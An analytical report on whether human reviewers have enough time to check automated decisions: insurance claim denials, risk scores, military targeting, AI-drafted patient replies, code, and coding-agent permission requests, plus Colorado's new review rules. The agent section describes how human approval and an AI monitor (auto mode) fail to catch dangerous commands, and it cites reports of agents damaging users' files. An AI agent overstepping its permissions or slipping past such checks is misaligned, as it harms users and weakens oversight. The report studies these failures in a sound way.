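The shortest documented reviews were at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Citing internal company documents, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's software, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis on the same claim. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the software sends the claim to a company doctor, who denies it as medically unnecessary. Former employees said doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

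At this average, spending a full minute on one claim in 50 would have left no time for the other 49. So at least 98% of the denials must have taken less than a minute each, which is too little time for a proper review of medical records. This doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since a good list of codes could produce correct denials without any doctor.

The speed also made the denials worthwhile. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and expected to save about $2.4 million a year by denying 17,800 claims, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and a doctor review, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, reviewing the claims would have cost more than paying them. Spending even five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken more than 70 doctors working full time for the two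 months.

This counts as automation bias, but the process Cigna designed seems to have caused it, rather than tiredness or misplaced trust. ProPublica found that Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had handled, though the report did not give a required number.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". That distinction makes little difference to a doctor who has to check the software's output. In a further rebuttal, Cigna said that it used the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received them, and automatically paid 94% of the claims. It said that medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes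 didn't match, and that the patient's doctor could resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

The 94% is the share of claims that the software approved. To judge the doctors' review, we would need to know how often they overrode a denial the software had proposed.

One case in ProPublica's report suggests that more time would not have prevented every error. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor, who had apparently consulted his records, upheld the denial because they didn't show an earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

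### A target for agreeing with the prediction

naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital, put a different pressure on its staff. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates how many days she will need in a nursing home. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage (the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans), bought naviHealth in 2020.

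*Finalist*, a collection of Ross and Herman's (2023) investigations for the health news outlet STAT, describes internal documents that set a target for case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's prediction. In 2023 the margin was less than 1%, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays had to add up to fewer than 101.

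Case managers gather the records and decide whether to press for more days, but only a physician can deny the extra days. One case manager had 27 patients, and at one point 40. If each of the 27 had a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1% margin would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. Keeping one patient for an extra week would miss the target unless another patient left early.

A case manager could also miss the target by chance. Suppose the prediction is right on average, but the number of days patients need varies around it with a standard deviation of eight days. In nearly half of all groups of 27 patients, the total days needed would then exceed the target.

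This target discouraged case managers from acting on mistakes they had already found, at least when the predicted stay was too short, whereas a review quota can discourage a checker from looking for the machine's mistakes. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that naviHealth fired her for filing documents late and for missing performance goals, including this one.

UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The company did not deny that the target existed, so the dispute is about how the target affected patients' care.

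UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest account of the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says physicians make every denial under Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict", while case managers use the tool to plan patients' discharge and help choose when to review their coverage.

Some of STAT's evidence conflicts with this. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth physician cited that estimate to assert that she no longer qualified for coverage, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Walter's case can't establish what UnitedHealth's physicians did later, because she had a different insurer and UnitedHealth had not yet bought naviHealth.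 In 2021 a naviHealth supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

The prediction could affect when physicians decide on a patient's coverage, even if they never saw it. If it leads a case manager to schedule a review for day 17, the physician has to decide that day whether the patient still qualifies. Without the prediction, that decision might have come a week later.

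Nobody has published how long naviHealth's physicians spend on a case, but its staffing doesn't imply a pace close to Cigna's. UnitedHealth's court filing lists about 1,500 case managers for continuing stays and 122 physicians. If each case manager has 27 patients who stay 17 days, about 27 stays end per physician on each working day. Even if every one of those stays needed a physician's decision, physicians would have nearly 18 minutes for each. This estimate combines a caseload from 2023 with staffing from 2026 and ignores the physicians' other work. It suggests that physicians had time for real reviews, but doesn't show whether they did them.

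### The lawsuits in late 2026

Families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed all but two contract claims. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A win for the families would establish that the company broke this promise, but not how many denials were medically wrong.

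In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce more evidence, granting six of the seven categories of requests in full or in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company denied the allegations again that September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). At that point the court had not certified a class, which would allow the families to sue on behalf of other patients.

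In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed, since Georgetown Law lists several later scheduling orders, the last from September 18.

The lawsuit against Cigna has also narrowed. A federal judge in California let part of it proceed in March 2025 but found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to support their claims for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx denied their treatment. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million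 pages. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs' class certification brief and later deadlines running into May 2027.

### What a reversed denial proves

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate to the families' complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

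If both numbers are right, appeals overturned about 0.18% of all the denials. As in content moderation, people choose whether to appeal, so the reversed denials are poor evidence about the other 99.8%, which nobody re-examined. The 0.2% appeal rate may not be specific to UnitedHealth, because PBS reported the same rate from federal data on 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021.

Appeals are more informative when more people make them. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. So appeals overturned almost one denial in ten, a far more useful minimum than 0.18%.

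A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. If a patient's doctor submits a missing test result or corrects a code on appeal, the first decision may have been reasonable given the evidence the reviewer had.

Borrowing a reversal rate from a different process is also risky. In a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers noted that about 80% of one group of prior authorization denials were overturned. She suggested that if this was at all typical of Cigna's other business, PxDx was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. The 80% rate was a good reason to ask Cigna for its own figures, but PxDx handles claims for cheap tests after treatment, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

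A random sample would avoid most of these problems. If independent doctors used the original evidence to re-examine 400 randomly chosen denials, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. An insurer could do this in a few weeks.

### Risk scores that officials rarely change

Officials who work with risk scores have left better records of how often they disagree with them. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. A clerk entered a person's answers to an interview and could change the category the computer assigned. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. The reasons given for making so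 few changes included lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was objective.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise the rating if they think it is too low. In an external audit in 2022, the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the system's rating in about 95% of cases.

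These figures suggest rubber-stamping, but as with any agreement rate, they can't prove it without the machine's error rate. They do set an upper limit on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = share of results changed ÷ share of results that were wrong

The table applies this to both systems. The error rates are hypothetical.

| If the computer was wrong in | Poland (0.58% changed) | VioGén (5% changed) |
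|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of cases | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 12% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 25% |

If the Polish computer was wrong in one case in ten, clerks corrected at most 6% of its errors, even if every change they made was right. A short interview is unlikely to sort people correctly more than 99% of the time, so the clerks probably missed most of the errors. The evidence that officers using VioGén missed most errors is much weaker, because they changed 5% of its ratings and could have caught a large share of its errors.

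Neither figure shows how much lack of time contributed, because clerks who fear their supervisor or trust the computer will also leave the category unchanged. The Polish count would also leave out cases where a clerk got the category she wanted by adjusting the answers before the computer scored them.

Deaths are a more serious sign of error, but they are also hard to interpret. Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that, in a review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, the system had rated 55 of the women at low or negligible risk. If most women receive those ratings, many of the women killed will have had them even if the ratings are informative. To judge the officers' check, we would also need to know how many of the 55 case files contained a warning that an officer with more time would have noticed.

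### Targets in Gaza and Iran

The best-known claim about rushed approval in war comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the Gaza war, officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of the system's results and found about 90% of them correct.

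The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure remains an allegation by a few insiders, unlike Cigna's 1.2 seconds, which comes from company records.

If the officers' account is right, what they were checking matters more than how long they took. Confirming that a target is male could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian whom the system had confused with a militant, however long the officer spent. If one in ten of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list would contain about 3,700 errors, and officers could find very few of them this way.

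Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken much longer. Fifty teams working in parallel would each have had 72 minutes per target, and planners could have reviewed many of the targets long before the war. To estimate the time for each check, we would need to know how many people did the checking and when they started.

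One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

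The reported causes would require different remedies. If officers ignored a warning because they were rushed, more time might have saved the children. If the intelligence was out of date, more time might not have helped unless officers also had the means to get newer information.

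## Checking the output of language models: drafts, code and permission requests

Most of the systems described so far produce something short, such as a mark on a scan, a risk score or a name on a list. A language model can write a letter, a report or a working program in seconds. To check it properly, a reviewer has to read all of it, and errors usually read as smoothly as the correct parts. Because the model can write faster than she can read, her queue can keep growing.

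In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each ask a model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A review quota that counted finished briefs would reward the second analyst.

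OpenAI announced in 2025 that AI models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, the review time alone limits the speedup with GPT-5 to 3.6 times. At that ratio, reviewing the output of a task that takes an expert 90 minutes would take 25 minutes, so one person could check only 19 such outputs in an eight-hour day. If the model produces each output in 54 seconds, checking it takes about 28 times as long as producing it. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-5, but greater accuracy doesn't reduce the time needed to read a report in full.

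### How much checking is worthwhile

People don't have to read everything in full, and Lijo uses a simple model to work out how long they should look. It assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, and that the chance of not yet having found it shrinks exponentially with time. The checking time that minimises the total cost in minutes is then:

checking time = average time to find an error × ln(error rate ÷ break-even rate)

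The break-even rate is the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but costs ten hours if it escapes. The break-even rate is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The formula gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | What the checker believes | Checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
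| 10% | 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% |

When the model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a well-informed checker saves more than 11 minutes per draft but misses just as many errors. In the last row, the checker thinks the model's error rate is a tenth of what it is, so she works as fast as she would with the better model and misses ten times as many errors.

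This gives a standard for how much checking is enough, which is needed in the dispute about complacency. However, the calculation counts the ten hours no matter who has to spend them. If an escaped error has little effect on the checker herself, it can be rational for her to check less than the calculated amount. The calculation also assumes that checking for longer always helps, but some students in the space-capsule simulation opened every reading and still missed the contradiction.

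Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on AI reviewers, not people. When he told a reviewer that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

Some evidence points to the same pattern in people. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities. Those with the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged that an exercise with little at stake wasn't worth checking carefully. Lijo points out that we can't tell from the published data which explanation is right.

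### Drafted replies to patients

Many primary care doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes in such drafts. In the simulation, described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

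The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately correct the errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

The ranges presumably describe the four faulty drafts separately. If so, seven to nine of the 20 doctors sent each one unedited, and four to eight more edited it but left the error in. Only 25% to 35% of the doctors would then have caught the error in each draft. A clinic that counted edited drafts as checked would overestimate how many errors its doctors had caught.

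Three-quarters of the doctors thought the drafts were safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. As in the prescribing experiment, work can feel easier because people are checking less.

Every doctor in the study had drafts, so there was no baseline. Some might have made similar mistakes when writing their own replies, so the result can't show how much of the problem was automation bias. The researchers also did not vary the number of messages or the time available. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, which may be a higher rate than doctors see in practice. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so doctors could catch an even smaller share at work. But they might also read more carefully when a real patient will receive the reply.

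Fluent writing could make errors harder to notice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a small test in which Kaur and colleagues asked health professionals to rate ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. The model's replies scored higher for empathy and readability, but showed no significant difference in accuracy or relevance. Someone who judged a reply by how well it read would have overrated the model.

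In a later study, researchers at Dartmouth analysed more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians. They found that AI drafts of replies often missed the clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). C4TBH reports that the researchers tested six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and that doctors could need more time to edit a draft than to write a reply from scratch.

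If correcting a draft would take a doctor as long as writing the message herself, she can save time only by sending it with its faults. Deleting it and starting again saves no time either, because she first has to read enough of it to know that she should. Under time pressure, she therefore has the most reason to send unedited the drafts that need the most work.

### Code written faster than people can review it

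Experiments have found mixed results on whether AI saves programmers time. Lijo cites one trial in which developers using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a small programming task in 56% less time. In another trial, by the research organisation METR, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

Lijo reanalysed METR's data on 246 tasks and found that AI slowed developers by 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the times. Since developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, the data can't show which tasks AI helped with, and the share could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. The tools in both trials are now old, and these figures measure time rather than the defects programmers missed.

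Padmakumar and colleagues found that developers handed over more of their work to AI when they had less time, but the researchers did not count missed mistakes either. There is still little direct evidence on whether busier code reviewers catch a smaller share of AI's errors.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers have more to check. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let an automated system approve the actions of the company's coding agent submit about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers' hours stay the same, they have about 20% less time for each request. These are the company's own figures for its product, and the customers who chose this setting may already have been more productive. Nuro, one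 of the customers, runs agents overnight and has finished pull requests ready for review by morning.

Code is easier to check than a letter to a patient because a reviewer can run and test it. In Lijo's example, halving the average time to find an error would cut the best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 when one draft in ten is wrong, and also halve the number of errors missed. Good tests might halve the time to find an error, although tests written by the same AI that wrote the code could repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

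### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent can run commands, change files and use websites, so a person may have to check its actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent asked by default for approval before every file change and command. Each request shows the proposed action, and the user allows or refuses it. Answering one takes only a moment, but a developer may get hundreds in a day.

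Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. We can't tell from an agreement rate alone which explanation matters more, because a careful user and one who refuses 3% of requests at random could both approve 97%.

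Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that its agent presents before starting work. Users therefore don't approve everything, but a plan is easier to understand than a command, and they may reject one just to ask for changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

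The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions for which users have turned permission requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether. Turning them off is a response to the same burden, much like alert fatigue in doctors.

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by planting an error in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

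This is a very low catch rate for errors that were meant to be obvious. It probably understates how careful developers are with their own work, because the testers were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The drop during the session fits fatigue or habit, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned testers to get the command early or late, so those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

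Few results show how volume affects people who check a language model's work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that measures the unwanted actions blocked and the total time users spend intervening, but the experiment compares three permission systems and does not vary how much time people have. A clearer test of pressure would place the same dangerous command at a random point in each session and give half of the testers a target for finishing.

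Anthropic ran its test to compare people with "auto mode", in which a second AI system decides whether to allow each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. If they behaved the same way as a second check behind auto mode, they would add very little protection.

The comparison looks less favourable to auto mode when people are careful. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The company wrote that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

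More review time would not solve every problem with permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the user had allowed actions without being asked each time, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some cases involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any instructions, and a user could not learn what they were by looking at the request for longer. Because the study started from reports of damage, its figures can't show how often such requests go wrong.

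Anthropic made auto mode the default for several types of subscription in August 2026. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission. The user sees fewer requests this way, and a larger share of them should deserve refusal. She should find it easier to stay alert than if she were approving hundreds of harmless commands, provided she can understand what each command does.

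### Newsrooms where the checker knows the story

Checking can be much quicker for someone who already knows what the output should say. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses AI to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions first. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms using the system. A journalist then checks what is left, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

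The 200 articles don't make a queue of 200 for one person. At Bergens Tidende, a regional newspaper that publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day, AI writes a short version of each finished story and the reporter responsible for it does the first check. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, gave Trattner these estimates:

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3–5 minutes |
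| Reporter checks the AI's version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it as well | 1–2 minutes |

Checking the AI's short version takes a reporter less time than writing one, but the reporter's and editor's checks together could take about four minutes, as long as many reporters would need to write it themselves. How much time the AI saves therefore depends partly on whether an editor would also have read a version the reporter wrote.

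Vold estimates that about one in ten short versions needs fixing, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses the main point. He says the AI "almost never" makes things up, and the newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at the newspaper's owner, Schibsted Media, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Trattner notes that both may be right, because summarising a finished story is a narrow task and the reporter knows the material.

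This account describes working practice and has no experimental controls. Vold's times are estimates, and he describes only the errors that people found. Trattner discloses that Schibsted and Bergens Tidende help fund his research centre. Still, his explanation for why these checks are quick is plausible. A reporter can compare the summary with what she remembers, while a doctor may have to open a patient's records to check a draft, and a programmer may have to work out what a colleague's agent was trying to do.

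A newspaper that moved the checks to a central desk to save reporters' time might lose this advantage. The desk's staff would have to read each story first, and a quota based on the few seconds reporters take to check would leave no time for that.

### A conference that limits submissions

Academic reviewers rarely know a paper in advance, and AI has made papers much easier to produce. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites a roughly 47-fold rise in papers that test a single statistical association in NHANES, an American health database, around the time language models became widely available. Many of these papers repeated one another. Each new one adds little knowledge but takes a reviewer about as long to check as before.

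STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 to deal with this problem. The organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They feared that a flood of submissions would leave the programme committee unable to discuss papers properly, so they limited each author to five. The new rules control submissions and set no target for how many papers a reviewer must finish.

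The organisers write that the 2025 and 2026 conferences "had ~800 submissions", which could mean 800 each or 800 altogether. It probably means 800 each, because they expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions in 2027 and cite increases of 50% and 66% at two similar conferences. Those rates would raise 800 submissions to about 1,200 and 1,330. If each year had received only about 400, the forecast would have meant that submissions would triple or quadruple.

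The public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and more than the organisers forecast. With a committee of 99, that is about 17 papers per member even if only one member reads each paper, compared with about eight at the earlier level. The limit of five papers per author may have kept the total from rising further, but it doesn't restrict thousands of authors who submit one paper each.

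Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this requirement adds some friction to generating papers with a few prompts. He worries that the video could disadvantage non-native English speakers, and that the five-paper limit could hurt students whose adviser is involved in many papers.

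The video mostly adds work for authors, since reviewers don't have to watch it under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. If they did, 17 videos of 25 minutes each would take a committee member about seven hours. But reviewers are allowed to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A reviewer with too many papers could do this to save time, so a sound paper might be rejected because its author explains it badly.

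Reviewers may use language models to help check proofs and search for earlier work, although the organisers expect them to evaluate each paper themselves. This could leave more time for the difficult parts, but reviewers then have another machine's output to check.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has set a limit for 2027 that is looser than STOC's for established authors and stricter for newcomers. It allows 20 papers per author, but only one for authors who have never published at a major conference in the field. STOC's organisers report that ICLR received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 a year earlier.

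Neither conference's limit on authors restricts how many papers each reviewer gets, so these limits are not workload caps. To keep a cap on papers per reviewer when submissions double, a conference would have to find twice as many reviewers or reject some papers without a full review.

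## Laws that ask whether the reviewer had enough time

Conferences choose how to protect reviewers' time, but in Colorado, a company that uses software to help decide whom to hire, insure or lend to may soon have to prove that its reviewers had enough time.

The duty comes from SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, it covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The company must then tell people about the system, explain any unfavourable decision and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. None of this applies without material influence, so a company has good reason to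 show that a person made the decision independently.

### A score the manager has seen

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters. Under the rules, the state presumes that a rank, score or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence about the person who decided. The rules list whether that person independently analyzed substantial information other than the output, and whether they had the authority, the subject expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

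In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The state presumes that the score influenced the decision because the manager saw it, but the employer can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

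The time requirement seems to be a late addition. In August the attorney general asked for comments on two possible tests, and Byte Back's summary of them covers the reviewer's evidence, independence, expertise and authority, but not time. The addition matters because a reviewer can have expertise and authority but too little time to use them, like a senior recruiter who gets ten seconds for each candidate.

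The phrase sets no minimum number of minutes, and it would be hard to choose one that suits every decision from a scholarship to a mortgage. Without a minimum, the company that pays for the reviewer's time also makes the first judgment about how much is necessary.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

An interim draft in October presumed that the tool's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that a trained reviewer might reach the same conclusion for independent reasons, so the presumption "penalizes accuracy". Arithmetic supports this objection. If a manager and a tool each judge 90% of candidates correctly and err independently,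 they will agree on a yes-or-no decision 82% of the time, even if the manager never sees the tool's output.

Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the employer reviewed the output, with no mention of whether the decision matched it. This no longer singles out managers who agreed with the score, but it extends the presumption to managers who saw the score and ignored it. Putting the burden on the company still seems reasonable, because a rejected candidate can't find out what the manager read or for how long.

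CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than that of California, which covers only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Crenshaw also asked for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, testified that many of the rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* for records of what human reviewers actually considered. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* also asked for "objective indicators" of human involvement, but its examples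 were mostly powers, such as authority to review relevant information and reject a recommendation. A company can grant those powers in a one-page policy, but it would have to produce Thornhill's records from individual decisions.

### A second review within 45 days

If the act covers a tool and the decision goes against someone, deadlines apply, which Staney lists for a rejected job candidate. The employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days and answer a request for more information within 15. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review. AI may not assist in the review.

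Deadlines like these can themselves create time pressure. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 candidates a month, 2% of them ask for a review, and a careful review takes 45 minutes. The 200 reviews take 150 hours, about a month's work for one person. If 10% ask, that person has 1,000 reviews to do in the same time, or nine minutes for each.

The employer could hire four more reviewers, or argue that so many reviews aren't commercially reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, listed factors including the company's capacity, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. Under that draft, a company with too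 few reviewers could have cited the shortage as a reason to refuse, though it would have had a much harder case if the decision had denied someone a basic need such as housing.

The same draft required a record of each review, including timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer, and a written justification for approving, modifying or overriding the output. Requiring a justification could also affect how people decide, because reviewers save less work by agreeing with the machine if they have to write specific reasons whether they agree or not. The attorney general revised the rules twice after August, so these details may have changed.

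### Enforcement is on hold

Companies are unlikely to face penalties when the act takes effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's earlier AI law, which SB 26-189 replaces, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), companies face no penalties or investigation for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

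Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reports that xAI has 28 days after final adoption of the rules to file that request. If the November 19 adoption date that Staney gives counts as final, the deadline is December 17. Even if the ruling came that day, companies would be protected through December 31, so the act will almost certainly take effect with enforcement still paused.

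Not all lawyers describe the pause in enforcement the same way. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* refers to an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, which would leave other companies less protected. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case, and companies will have 60 days to correct a violation.

### California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

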